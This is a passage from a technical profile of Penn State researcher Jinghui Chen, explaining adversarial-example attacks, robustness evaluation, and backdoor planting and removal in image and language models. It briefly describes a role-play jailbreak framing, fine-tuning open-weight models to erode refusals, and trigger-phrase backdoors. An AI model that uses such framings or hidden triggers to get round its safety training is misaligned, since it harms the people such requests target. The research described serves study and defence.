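# Jinghui Chen: from a UCLA doctorate in machine learning to language model safety at Penn State

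## Education, appointments and the ideas behind the work

Jinghui Chen is a computer scientist at Pennsylvania State University who studies how machine learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It can do very well on ordinary inputs and very badly on inputs an attacker has prepared. Chen first studied this problem in image classifiers, but most of the recent work is on language models.

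Penn State's staff directory entry, *Jinghui Chen*, lists Chen as an assistant professor in Informatics and Intelligent Systems. It is one of three departments in the College of Information Sciences and Technology, according to Penn State's *College of IST awards seed grants to five research projects*. Another department covers privacy and cybersecurity, so Chen works on attacks from outside the college's security department. Chen is also a faculty affiliate of the Center for Socially Responsible Artificial Intelligence. The center opened in 2020 to fund and promote AI research that considers social and ethical consequences, according to Penn State's *Center for Socially Responsible AI awards Big Ideas Grants to five projects*.

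### A doctorate at two universities

Chen graduated from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2015 with a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering and information science. The directory lists only one later entry, a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 2021. In the front matter of the doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating and Understanding Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), Chen wrote of a six-year doctorate and listed the posts held during it. The earlier posts were all at the University of Virginia, where Chen was a teaching assistant in systems and information engineering from 2015 to 2017, a research assistant in computer science in 2017–18, and a teaching assistant in computer science in 2018–19. The first UCLA post, a research assistantship, dates from 2019–20. Going by these posts, Chen spent about four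 of the six years in Virginia and two in Los Angeles.

Chen moved to UCLA because of the adviser, Quanquan Gu, who works on statistical machine learning and on optimization, the mathematics of finding the settings that minimize some measure of error. UCLA Samueli (2018), the university's engineering school, listed Gu among sixteen professors joining in the 2018–19 academic year, after an assistant professorship at Virginia. In the dissertation, Chen thanks Gu for the chance to transfer as well. Chen seems to have moved later than Gu, having still held a Virginia post in 2018–19. Chen also thanks two labmates, Xiao Zhang and Yaodong Yu, who "stayed with me back in UVa" for a year, which Chen does not date but which was probably 2018–19. Gu is now an associate professor at UCLA and leads a laboratory there.

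Gu chaired the dissertation committee. The other members were Charu Aggarwal, Adnan Darwiche, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Deanna Needell. Hsieh, a specialist in large-scale machine learning, had joined UCLA in the same round of hiring as Gu. Aggarwal knew Chen from IBM.

### Four internships

Chen spent part of 2016 at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, where Aggarwal and Saket Sathe mentored Chen in outlier detection, the task of finding data points that do not fit with the rest. A joint paper followed in 2017.

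The internship that mattered most for Chen's later work was in 2018 at the research arm of JD, the Chinese online retailer. Jinfeng Yi arranged it as a remote position hosted by JD's Silicon Valley centre, and Chen credits Yi with the decision to "get me on board with the adversarial machine learning research". The publication list in Chen's dissertation supports this. None of the six papers from 2015 to 2018 is about attacks; they cover optimization, statistics, outlier detection and random forests, a type of classifier. Three of the five papers from 2020 are about attacks, and Yi co-wrote one of them.

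Chen interned at Twitter under Yao Wu in 2019, doing work Chen called "more engineering-oriented". The last internship, at Microsoft Research in 2020, was fully remote because of the pandemic. Yu Cheng and Zhe Gan supervised it and later co-authored a paper with Chen on more efficient ways to train robust models. That paper became the basis for a chapter of Chen's dissertation.

### Penn State, and the grants there

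Chen passed the final defence on 28 May 2021 and joined Penn State that autumn, on the tenure track. Chen's personal homepage is consistent with that date, listing a Penn State undergraduate supervised from Fall 2021. Two weeks before the defence, Chen received an Outstanding Graduate Student Research Award from UCLA's computer science department. The department gave four that year, according to *Jie Wang won the Outstanding Graduate Student Research Award* (alexhang, 2021).

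At Penn State, Chen has won at least two of the college's internal seed grants, on fairly different topics. Faculty members write short proposals, colleagues review them, and the grants pay for early results that might support a bid for larger outside funding.

The earlier grant, reported in Penn State's *College of IST announces eight seed grant recipients*, funded a study of backdoor attacks on federated learning. Federated learning trains one model across many devices or institutions without pooling their data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. Chen's proposal dealt with federated learning that relies on distillation, in which one model learns by imitating the outputs of others.

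The later grant, reported in Penn State's *College of IST awards seed grants to six research projects*, went to a project on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. The project's title is nearly the same as that of TruthFlow, a method that Chen and three colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. The project addresses reliability and does not involve an attacker. The research summary on Chen's homepage covers both, describing methods and evaluations that make machine learning systems "robust, efficient, and reliable".

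### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The usual case is a photograph with faint noise added. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives a different answer.

A toy classifier makes it easier to see how so little noise can do so much. Say it looks at a grey picture of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies every brightness by a weight, either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A certain picture of a cat has a total of 0.2. An attacker who knows the weights now darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes lowers the total by only 0.0003. But there are a thousand of them, all pulling the same way, so the total drops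 by 0.3, to −0.1, and the answer is no longer "cat". (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.)

Real networks are not simple sums, so the attacker has to search for a good change. Chen writes the search as a maximization:

max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is, δ is the change that the attacker adds, and ε limits the size of that change. In the dissertation's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Chen set ε at 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 steps of brightness in a digital image. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the limit was 0.3, roughly ten times larger, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its limit.

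Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each one within the fixed limit. Suppose the toy classifier gets ten cat pictures right, but only four have totals above 0.3. Its ordinary accuracy on these pictures is 100%, and its robust accuracy is 40%.

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which way to push each pixel. In the black-box setting, as Chen uses the term, the attacker can only send in pictures and read the model's scores. This is slower, but the attacker can still see whether a small change helped. If changing one pixel of the cat picture lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.1997, the attacker keeps the change. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only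 the final answer. Nearly every small change to the cat picture still returns "cat", so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the change helped. Chen calls this setting the most practical because outsiders often have no further access, and notes that most attacks without access to a model's internals need a great many queries for a single success.

### Adversarial training, and models that only look robust

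Adversarial training is the standard defence. It means training a model on attacked versions of its own training data so that it learns to resist them. As a formula it puts the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

min over θ of the average, over all training pictures, of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The computer takes a batch of pictures, alters them with an attack on the current model, adjusts the model's parameters so that it does better on the altered pictures, and repeats the process with the next batch.

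In the cat example, suppose that 500 of the 1,000 pixels always show background and don't help to identify a cat. Ordinary training does little to remove their weights, because they do little harm. Adversarial training pushes these weights toward zero, because an attacker can exploit any weight that isn't zero. With those 500 weights at zero, the most that an attacker can subtract falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If the background had added nothing to the total, the picture that scored 0.2 now scores 0.05 under attack and is still classified as a cat.

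Adversarial training takes extra computing time because every training step includes an attack, and an attack on a real network can itself take many steps. Chen judged in 2021 that it helped a great deal compared with ordinary training, but that the robustness it gave was "still far from satisfactory" and defences had improved little since its invention.

A defence can make a model falsely robust, meaning that the model resists standard attacks but fails against a better-suited one. Many attacks follow the gradient, the slope that shows which small changes raise the loss fastest. If the designer of the toy classifier rounds the total to the nearest whole number before anyone can read it, an attacker who follows the reported total finds that small changes don't affect it and gives up. But the classifier still decides on the exact total, so the altered picture from before still fools it. Hard-label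 attacks don't use the total, so the rounding doesn't hinder them. They can therefore also be used to check other people's claims of robustness, a use Chen took up in the doctoral work.

### Backdoors

An attacker makes an adversarial example by altering the input to an existing model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model beforehand, planting hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

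An attacker could add a few hundred pictures to the training data of a road sign classifier, showing stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labeled "speed limit". The trained model would classify ordinary stop signs correctly and pass its tests, but it would label a stop sign with the sticker "speed limit". The same sticker works every time, so the attacker needs no new calculation for each picture. The defender has the harder job of looking for a trigger without knowing what it is or whether there is one.

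Federated learning makes this worse because participants keep their data private, which is also why people like it. If twenty hospitals train a model together without sharing their patient records, nobody at the centre can check the records for tampering, and one dishonest participant may be enough to corrupt the model.

### Safety alignment, jailbreaks and open-weight models

A large language model (LLM) learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it, including much that its developers would not want it to repeat. Safety alignment is training that makes a language model follow human values, which includes refusing harmful requests. An aligned model should tell a user which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but refuse to explain how to gas a neighbour with them.

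A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. For example, the user with the neighbour might instead ask for a crime novel chapter in which a chemist explains the method to an apprentice, with exact quantities.

As with an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for an input on which its training fails. Unlike in the image problem, the change does not have to be small or go unnoticed, so there is no obvious limit ε on its size. Success is also harder to score, because a cat picture has a correct label, whereas someone has to judge whether a chapter with vague quantities counts as a harmful answer. Two research groups that judge differently can report different success rates for the same attack.

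An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can filter requests, close an account or fix a weakness for all users at once. These measures don't protect a copy on someone else's computer. The owner of that copy permanently has white-box access and doesn't need a clever prompt to get around the model's safeguards. A short round of further training on examples in which the model complies with harmful requests can erode its tendency to refuse. The owner can also plant a backdoor and pass the model on, so that it refuses harmful requests until a user types the trigger phrase.

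## Doctoral research on optimization and adversarial robustness

Chen's doctoral research began with optimization. In two early papers with Gu, from 2016 and 2017, Chen looked for faster ways to fit models in which most parameters are zero. A later paper was about training neural networks in general.

### Padam, a compromise between two training methods

To train a neural network, a computer repeatedly measures the loss on a small batch of examples, calculates the gradient and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), all parameters share one learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Adaptive methods such as Adam adjust the rate for each parameter, raising it where past gradients have been small. They make faster progress early in training, but researchers had noticed that image classifiers trained this way often did worse on new pictures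 than classifiers trained using SGD with momentum, which follows an average of recent gradients.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Generalization Gap of Adaptive Gradient Methods*, proposed a method called Padam that adapts only partially. They presented it at the IJCAI conference in 2020. Its update rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αₜ · mₜ / v̂ₜᵖ

Here θₜ stands for the parameters at step t, αₜ for the base learning rate and mₜ for a running average of recent gradients. For each parameter, v̂ₜ is the highest value so far of a running average of its squared gradients. Padam introduces the exponent p. The method is the same as SGD with momentum when p = 0, because the division then has no effect, and the same as Amsgrad, a variant of Adam, when p = 1/2. The team settled on p = 1/8 for image classifiers.

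The team blamed the poor results of adaptive methods on what they called the "small learning rate dilemma". In one of their training runs, v̂ ranged from about 0.00000003 for some parameters to 0.04 for others. At p = 1/2, dividing by v̂ᵖ multiplies the step by about 5,800 for the smallest v̂ and by 5 for the largest. People choose a small base rate to keep the parameters with huge multipliers from overshooting. In these experiments it was 0.001, compared with 0.1 for SGD. Late in the run, the training schedule twice cuts the rate to a tenth of its value. SGD improves a lot after these cuts, but an adaptive method that started at 0.001 has almost stopped moving. At p = 1/8 the multipliers are only about 9 and 1.5, so Padam can also start at 0.1.

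On CIFAR-10, a standard network called ResNet-18 reached 95.00% test accuracy with SGD, 92.89% with Adam and 94.94% with Padam. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 kinds of object, the figures were 77.77%, 71.72% and 77.85%. Padam therefore avoided Adam's lower accuracy but only matched SGD's final results. Its advantage over SGD was faster progress early in training. It also has one more setting to tune, p, which the team set to 0.4 and 0.2 for two small language models.

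Chen and colleagues also proved a bound on how fast Padam approaches a point where the gradient is zero. After T steps with d parameters, the expected squared size of the gradient is at most of the order of

√d / T^(3/4 − s/2) + d/T

where s, between 0 and 1/2, describes how quickly the gradients add up over time. In the worst case, s = 1/2, the leading term is √(d/T), which matches the known rate for SGD. When most gradients are zero or close to it, s is smaller and the bound shrinks faster. The proof is about training, though. It doesn't explain why Padam does better than Adam on new pictures, and for that the evidence is experimental.

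### The min-max problem

In the dissertation, Chen writes the nested problem of adversarial training as

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ)

As before, ℓ is the loss, θ the model's parameters and δ the attacker's change. The i-th of the n training pictures is xᵢ, and its correct label is yᵢ. Δ is the set of permitted changes, usually those that move no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximization finds the worst change for each picture separately, and the outer minimization finds the parameters that minimize the average loss under those changes.

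The dissertation examines how to measure robustness and what determines it. Measuring a trained model's robustness requires holding θ fixed and solving the inner maximization as well as possible, because a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. To find what determines robustness, researchers must identify what limits the outer minimization, which could be the data, the network's architecture or the training method.

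### An attack that never leaves the limit

The usual way to solve the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.50 and ε is 0.05, so the attacker may raise it to 0.55 at most. With steps of 0.03, PGD moves the pixel to 0.53 and then to 0.56. That is over the limit, so PGD moves it back to 0.55, a correction called projection. Further steps push against the limit again, and many pixels end up changed by nearly ε.

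With Dongruo Zhou, Gu and Jinfeng Yi, who had arranged the JD internship, Chen built an attack on an older optimization method named after Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe. At each step it works out which permitted picture would be best for the attacker if the slope were the same everywhere. That picture, v, always has every pixel moved up or down by the full ε. The attack then goes only part of the way towards it:

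xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ(vₜ − xₜ)

With γ = 0.3, the pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.515 and then to about 0.526. It approaches 0.55 without reaching it, so an attack that succeeds early changes the picture less. No projection is needed, because any point between two permitted pictures is also permitted.

Chen reports tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. With ε at 0.05, PGD and the Frank-Wolfe attack both succeeded every time. PGD took 8.7 steps on average and changed pixels by up to 0.049, while Frank-Wolfe took 4.8 steps and changed them by up to 0.019. In the black-box setting, the Frank-Wolfe attack estimates the gradient by changing the picture slightly in random directions and comparing the scores. The better version of this attack succeeded on 98.4% of the pictures with about 15,100 queries each, compared with 88.0% and 26,300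 queries for a PGD attack that estimated gradients in a similar way.

Frank-Wolfe lost most of its white-box advantage against an adversarially trained model. It succeeded on 24.3% of images and PGD on 24.0%, and the two methods changed the images by almost the same amount. Frank-Wolfe seems to help more by saving effort on easy targets than by succeeding against hard ones.

### RayS and falsely robust models

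In the hard-label setting, an attacker sees only the model's predicted label and has no scores from which to estimate a gradient. RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020, instead measures how far a picture must be changed in a given direction before its label changes, with a shorter distance meaning a better attack.

There are infinitely many directions, so RayS searches only those that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It starts by raising every value. Suppose the label changes from "cat" once every value has gone up by 0.05. RayS then reverses the direction for a block of pixels and tests the new picture at the same distance, 0.05. If the label is still "cat", the new direction is no better, and RayS drops it after a single query. If the label has changed, RayS uses repeated halving to find the exact distance at which it changes, perhaps 0.04, and keeps the new direction.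 It begins with large blocks and moves on to smaller ones, because neighbouring pixels often need to change the same way. The search is greedy, so it can settle on a direction that no single reversal improves even though a better one exists.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of the pictures against an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and half of its successes took fewer than 300 queries. The best earlier hard-label attack in the comparison succeeded on 39.9% of the pictures against one of the two ImageNet networks and 36.0% against the other. Chen acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair because the older attacks were designed for a different measure of distance.

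Chen's "average decision boundary distance" is the average, over all test pictures, of how much the most altered pixel has to change before the model gives a different label. Robust accuracy counts only whether an attack succeeds within ε, so with a limit of 0.031, a picture whose label changes at 0.030 counts the same as one whose label changes at 0.001. The average distance reflects that difference, but it is an estimate, and a weaker attack gives a longer distance. For one adversarially trained model, RayS gave 0.038 and an older attack gave 0.060.

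Chen and Gu then tested RayS on five published defences, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ε = 0.031. Two were standard adversarial training and TRADES, a 2019 variant that adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's output. The other three were newer and had better reported results.

| Defence | Robust accuracy under PGD (100 steps) | Robust accuracy under RayS | Average decision boundary distance (RayS) |
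|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 54.0% | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 57.3% | 0.040 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1% | 42.5% | 0.029 |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% | 0.030 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% | 0.031 |

PGD does more damage than RayS to the two older defences, as expected, since PGD has full access to the model and RayS uses only its output labels. But RayS does much more damage than PGD to the three newer defences, and under RayS all three are less accurate than the methods they were supposed to improve on. Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy is 28 points lower under RayS than under PGD. A model is no more robust than the strongest attack on it shows, so the PGD results overstated the robustness of these three defences.

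Chen offers a partial explanation. PGD is designed to raise a loss that depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct label. Two altered cat pictures might both get 50% for "cat", with one getting 45% for "dog" and the other having its remaining 50% spread over nine labels. The loss is the same for both, but the first is much closer to being misclassified. The results fit this explanation to some extent, since attacks that used the same loss usually did about equally well, whether or not they had access to the model's internals.

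False robustness was common. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 defended models. Published robustness figures had often been more than 10 percentage points too high, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). AutoAttack later became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Chen had also set up a leaderboard, based on RayS.

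### How robust could a classifier be?

By 2020 several theorists had proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain kinds of data, but nobody knew whether real images met the conditions of those proofs. Chen and Xiao Zhang, who contributed equally, studied this question with Gu and David Evans.

They needed pictures whose statistics they could analyse, so they used image generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. Suppose a classifier gets at least a share α of the pictures in every class wrong. Those mistakes occupy some region in the space of random numbers, and an attacker succeeds from any point close enough to that region. A theorem about the bell curve gives the smallest possible size of this larger area, which leads to a ceiling:

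robust accuracy ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

The full version has a small correction term. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. L is the fastest rate at which the picture changes as the random numbers change. If ε/L is 1 and the classifier errs on 5% of ordinary pictures, the ceiling is about 75%. A smaller L lowers the ceiling, because an attacker making the same change to the picture can then change the random numbers more.

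For ten classes of generated ImageNet-style pictures, the ceiling was 81.8% at a limit of 2.0. This limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes across the whole picture, so it isn't comparable with the per-pixel limits above. The best trained classifier, which used TRADES, reached 49.1%. At a limit of 3.0, the ceiling was 80.0% and the best trained classifier reached 27.8%.

The upper bound on robustness might be too high for any classifier to reach, so the team also ran attacks limited to pictures the generator can produce. Classifiers were much more robust to these attacks, with results closer to the upper bound. In theory, these results give a lower bound on the best achievable robustness, since a perfect classifier for all other pictures is at least conceivable. But this lower bound is only as reliable as the attack, and Chen describes the search for generated pictures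 that fool a classifier as hard. The team concluded that the known impossibility proofs don't apply to real images. Their evidence suggests this, but it comes from generated pictures and from values of L estimated by sampling.

### Wider networks are more accurate but less stable

If the data leaves room for improvement, the network might be limiting robustness. Researchers commonly believed that adversarial training works better with wider networks, which have more units in each layer. Chen and Boxi Wu, who contributed equally, tested this belief with Deng Cai, Xiaofei He and Gu, and published the results in 2021.

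Chen and coauthors split robustness into two requirements: a model must label the original picture correctly, and an attack must not change that label. They called the share of pictures whose label stays the same, right or wrong, "perturbation stability". A model that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable, even though it can't tell pictures apart.

With TRADES on CIFAR-10, making a network ten times wider raised its ordinary accuracy from 76.26% to 84.90% but lowered its stability from 69.33% to 67.25%. Robust accuracy rose from 47.81% to 54.18%, but it was already slightly higher, at 54.45%, at five times the width. The study therefore shows that wide networks gain less robustness than they could, not that they are less robust than narrow ones.

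The team's theoretical explanation is that the loss can change more steeply in a wider network, by an amount that grows with the square root of the width. They proved an upper limit on the steepness, which doesn't show that wide networks come close to it. Their measurements during training support the explanation, since the wider networks were steeper.

Their remedy was to adjust λ, the weight that training gives to resisting attacks relative to classifying ordinary images correctly. People usually tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a large one to save time. Raising it from 6 to 18 on the widest network brought robust accuracy to 56.43% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.7 points. The team also wrote a procedure that adjusts λ automatically during training. It reached 56.46% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for trying six values by hand.

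### Backward Smoothing

Those hours are also a problem, and the many-step attacks account for much of them. Fast adversarial training (Fast AT), which other researchers introduced in 2020, uses a one-step attack. It works only if the attack starts from a random point within the limit. Otherwise, training can suddenly collapse, and the model's robust accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero.

Chen, working with Yu Cheng, Zhe Gan, Gu and Jingjing Liu, studied why a random start makes such a difference. They measured how much each attack raised the loss during training. An attack is supposed to raise it every time, but the one-step attack without a random start sometimes lowered it. The team's explanation is that random starts have a smoothing effect. A neural network's loss surface is rough, so the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the loss a full step away. Training from many random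 points nearby is like averaging the surface, which makes one long step more reliable.

A small random change to the pixels may hardly affect the model's output, however, so the smoothing is limited. Backward Smoothing therefore starts from the output. It picks a random shift in the model's scores, takes one gradient step to find a change to the picture that pushes the scores that way, and starts the attack from there. The attack itself takes one more step. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Chen reports these results:

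| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AT | 46.30% | 82 minutes |
| Backward Smoothing | 52.50% | 164 minutes |
| TRADES | 52.74% | 482 minutes |

Backward Smoothing takes twice as long as Fast AT and gains 6.2 points. It comes within a quarter of a point of TRADES in about a third of the time. The gap was wider on a larger network under AutoAttack, where Backward Smoothing had 51.13% and TRADES 53.08%. Both the network and the attack differed in that test, so it is hard to say which widened the gap.

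### CIFAR-10 robustness in 2026

These figures were competitive in 2020 and 2021, but the best models now score much higher. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists for a limit of 8/255, nearly the same as Chen's 0.031. Their average robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%, about what TRADES scored in the dissertation. The most robust model reaches 75.28%, but it is also a much bigger network, with 94 layers and a widening factor of 16, compared with 34 and 10 for the TRADES model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model of the same size first, probably because it used another version of the leaderboard.

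Even the leading model fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures. Robustness also still reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. This model gets 93.6% of them right, while the best model without adversarial training gets 99.5%, according to Bunzel.

Fast training on small networks has improved less. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with ResNet-18, averaged over four runs. This is the best result among the fast methods it compares, 0.46 points above the previous best. The only method in the comparison that does better uses multi-step attacks and requires several times as much computation. The sudden collapse that Chen's team studied also remains a problem. Without an added safeguard, the same training method collapsed in half of its runs.

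## The Penn State group and the turn to language models

### What Chen planned in 2021

Chen was already planning to work on language models in 2021. In the last chapter of the dissertation, Chen proposed studying robustness in physical settings, where an attack that works on a still photograph can fail when the viewpoint changes. Chen also wanted to study robustness on discrete data, such as text and graphs, and to make robust training more efficient for large models, such as the language models BERT and GPT-3.

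Text is awkward to attack because a word can only be kept or replaced, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter and the gradient shows whether that helps. Chen gave the example of an attacker who gets a story past a fake news detector by replacing "pleased" with "delighted". Chen hoped to extend the kind of search used in RayS to such cases, but first had to define the distance between two texts.

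Chen wrote that adversarial training on large models was "almost computationally infeasible" and proposed combining Backward Smoothing with optimizers designed for particular tasks. The 2021 plan, written about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, did not mention safety alignment or jailbreaks. Chen anticipated the move to text and large models, but not the safety questions that came to dominate the group's work. The titles of Chen's later papers give no sign that the work on physical settings went ahead.

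### Attacks on text classifiers

Chen began working on text with Fenglong Ma soon after arriving at Penn State. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attacks text classifiers in the hard-label setting by replacing words with synonyms.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a film review as positive. LeapAttack replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can without losing the wrong label. After that it tries to improve the remaining replacements. It represents each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. For each replaced word, it tries k synonyms and estimates a useful direction:

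g = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ (μₗ − μ̄) · dₗ

Here dₗ is the step from the current word to the l-th synonym. The score μₗ is +1 if the classifier still gives the wrong label with that synonym and −1 if it doesn't, and μ̄ is the average score. LeapAttack then picks the synonym that lies closest to direction g and starts the next round. At the end it keeps the successful version closest in meaning to the original.

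Ye and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers, including BERT, and eight datasets. All the methods they compared had identical success rates because they used the same random start, which alone determines whether an attack succeeds. The methods differed only in the quality of the altered texts. In most cases LeapAttack changed the fewest words and preserved the meaning best. Its weakness is that it needs many queries to estimate gradients. According to *LBA* (2026), a later method, HQA-Attack, addresses this problem.

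### Erasing a backdoor with ten pictures

Chen was also working on backdoors. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) addresses the case where a defender has obtained a trained image classifier from an untrusted source. The defender has a few clean images but knows nothing about any trigger or the attacker's target label.

Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) is another min-max problem:

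min over m of [ α · avg ℓ(x, y; m⊙θ) + β · max over Δ of avg ℓ(x + Δ, y; m⊙θ) + γ‖m‖₁ ]

The averages are taken over the defender's clean pictures. The defender keeps the parameters θ fixed and adjusts only the mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each parameter. The product m⊙θ multiplies each parameter by its number, so 1 leaves a parameter unchanged and 0 sets it to zero.

The inner maximization finds a stand-in trigger, Δ. Adversarial training finds the worst change for each picture separately, but here a single Δ has to work on all of them, as a real trigger would. AWM also uses a different limit. It caps the total change to the picture, ‖Δ‖₁, at τ, so Δ can alter a few pixels a great deal, much as a sticker does.

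The outer minimization has three aims, weighted by α, β and γ. It keeps the model's labels for clean pictures correct, makes the model give the correct label even when Δ is present, and pushes the mask's numbers toward zero, which weakens parameters that contribute little to correct answers.

The computer starts with every number in the mask at 1. In each round it builds a new Δ from scratch, taking several steps that raise the loss and shrinking the result if it exceeds τ. It then holds Δ fixed and adjusts the mask for several steps. The next round searches the masked model, so it can find any weakness that remains. Δ doesn't have to match the real trigger, which for the road sign classifier is the yellow sticker. Another pattern works if it exploits the same parameters.

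In the hardest test, the defender had ten CIFAR-10 pictures, one per class, plus flipped and cropped versions. The figures below are averages over five backdoor attacks on ResNet-18. Attack success is the share of pictures with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. A harmless ten-class model would have an attack success of about 10%.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
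| None | 88.2% | 99.5% |
| IBAU, which retrains the parameters | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| ANP, which removes whole neurons | 61.9% | 36.2% |
| AWM | 75.1% | 9.8% |

AWM reduced all five backdoors to about chance level. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 points, although the loss was only 3 points with 500 pictures. It did less well on a small network called VGG, where one backdoor still worked 45% of the time when the defence used 50 pictures. Chai and Chen left open whether an attacker who knows how AWM works could get around it. That is a significant gap, because many defences had failed against better-suited attacks in Chen's RayS tests.

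### PromptFix

Two years later the group adapted the idea to language models. Searching for a trigger is harder in text, and a defender may have only a few examples. *PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model unchanged and places "soft tokens" in front of the text. A soft token is a list of adjustable numbers that takes the place of a word in the model's input but need not correspond to any real word.

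PromptFix uses two sets of them. The set t imitates the trigger, and the set p counteracts it:

min over p of [ w · avg ℓ(p⊕x, y) − min over t of avg ℓ(p⊕t⊕x, y′) ]

The sign ⊕ means placing one piece of text before another, y′ is the attacker's label, and w sets the weight of ordinary accuracy. The inner search finds the t that most reliably produces y′. The outer search finds a p that makes y′ as hard as possible to produce while keeping the labels of ordinary text correct. Another term keeps p from changing how the model represents clean text. To use the repaired model, the defender adds p to every input.

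Zhang and colleagues tested PromptFix on 100 backdoored classifiers of product reviews. With only two training examples, it cut average attack success from 91.1% to 15.9%, but accuracy fell from 88.4% to 75.9%. DBS, an earlier method that reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the model, cut attack success further, to 12.3%, but left accuracy at 64.1%. With four examples, the two methods removed backdoors about equally well, and accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with PromptFix.

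Some backdoors still worked after PromptFix was applied. When the trigger was a type of sentence structure, the attack succeeded 55.9% of the time. PromptFix also depends on the attacker having a fixed target label, so Zhang and colleagues said that it did not directly apply to models that write text, which can respond in countless ways.

### Models that write and draw

Chen's first study of a text-generating model, *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2022), examined how much GPT-2 copies from its training data, without any attacker involved. The team chose GPT-2, already an old model, because researchers had rebuilt its training collection of more than eight million web documents. They presented the work at a conference in 2023.

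The team took 10,000 texts for each combination of four model sizes and three ways of choosing the next word, 120,000 in all. For each text, a search engine retrieved the ten most similar training documents, and a second program looked for matching passages and classified them as verbatim copying, paraphrase, or reuse of an idea in a longer or shorter form. Verbatim matches had to be at least 256 characters long.

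When the largest model chose words without restriction, the program flagged about 1.5% of its texts. Copying was generally more common in larger models. It was also more common when the model chose only among the most likely next words, a popular way to improve quality.

Further training could make copying much worse. The team trained the smallest GPT-2 on papers about the coronavirus and generated text by sampling each word from the 40 most likely. The model paraphrased those papers in 5.5% of its texts and reused their ideas in 4.9%. A version trained on scientific abstracts copied almost nothing. The coronavirus papers were much more similar to each other, which seems to explain part of the difference. In a separate comparison, removing about 11,000 near-duplicates cut the paraphrase rate from 6.0% to 4.1%.

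Lee and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the program misses many cases. This is convincing for verbatim copying but less certain for ideas, since only 62% of the cases flagged as idea plagiarism were correct in one manual check. They also warn that newer models may behave differently.

The work on image generators was closer to Chen's doctoral research. Artists can use Glaze to add faint noise to their pictures before posting them online, so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong style. PhotoGuard uses noise to prevent convincing edits of a photograph. Both tools use adversarial examples as protection. In *IMPRESS*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this protection survives attempts to remove it.

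Generators such as Stable Diffusion compress a picture and then rebuild it. The team noticed that an ordinary picture comes back nearly unchanged, whereas a protected one comes back visibly different. IMPRESS uses this to clean the picture:

min over x of [ ‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α · max(distance(x, x_protected) − limit, 0) ]

In the generator, E compresses a picture and D rebuilds it. The first term favours a picture that changes little when compressed and rebuilt, and the second keeps the picture looking like the protected version.

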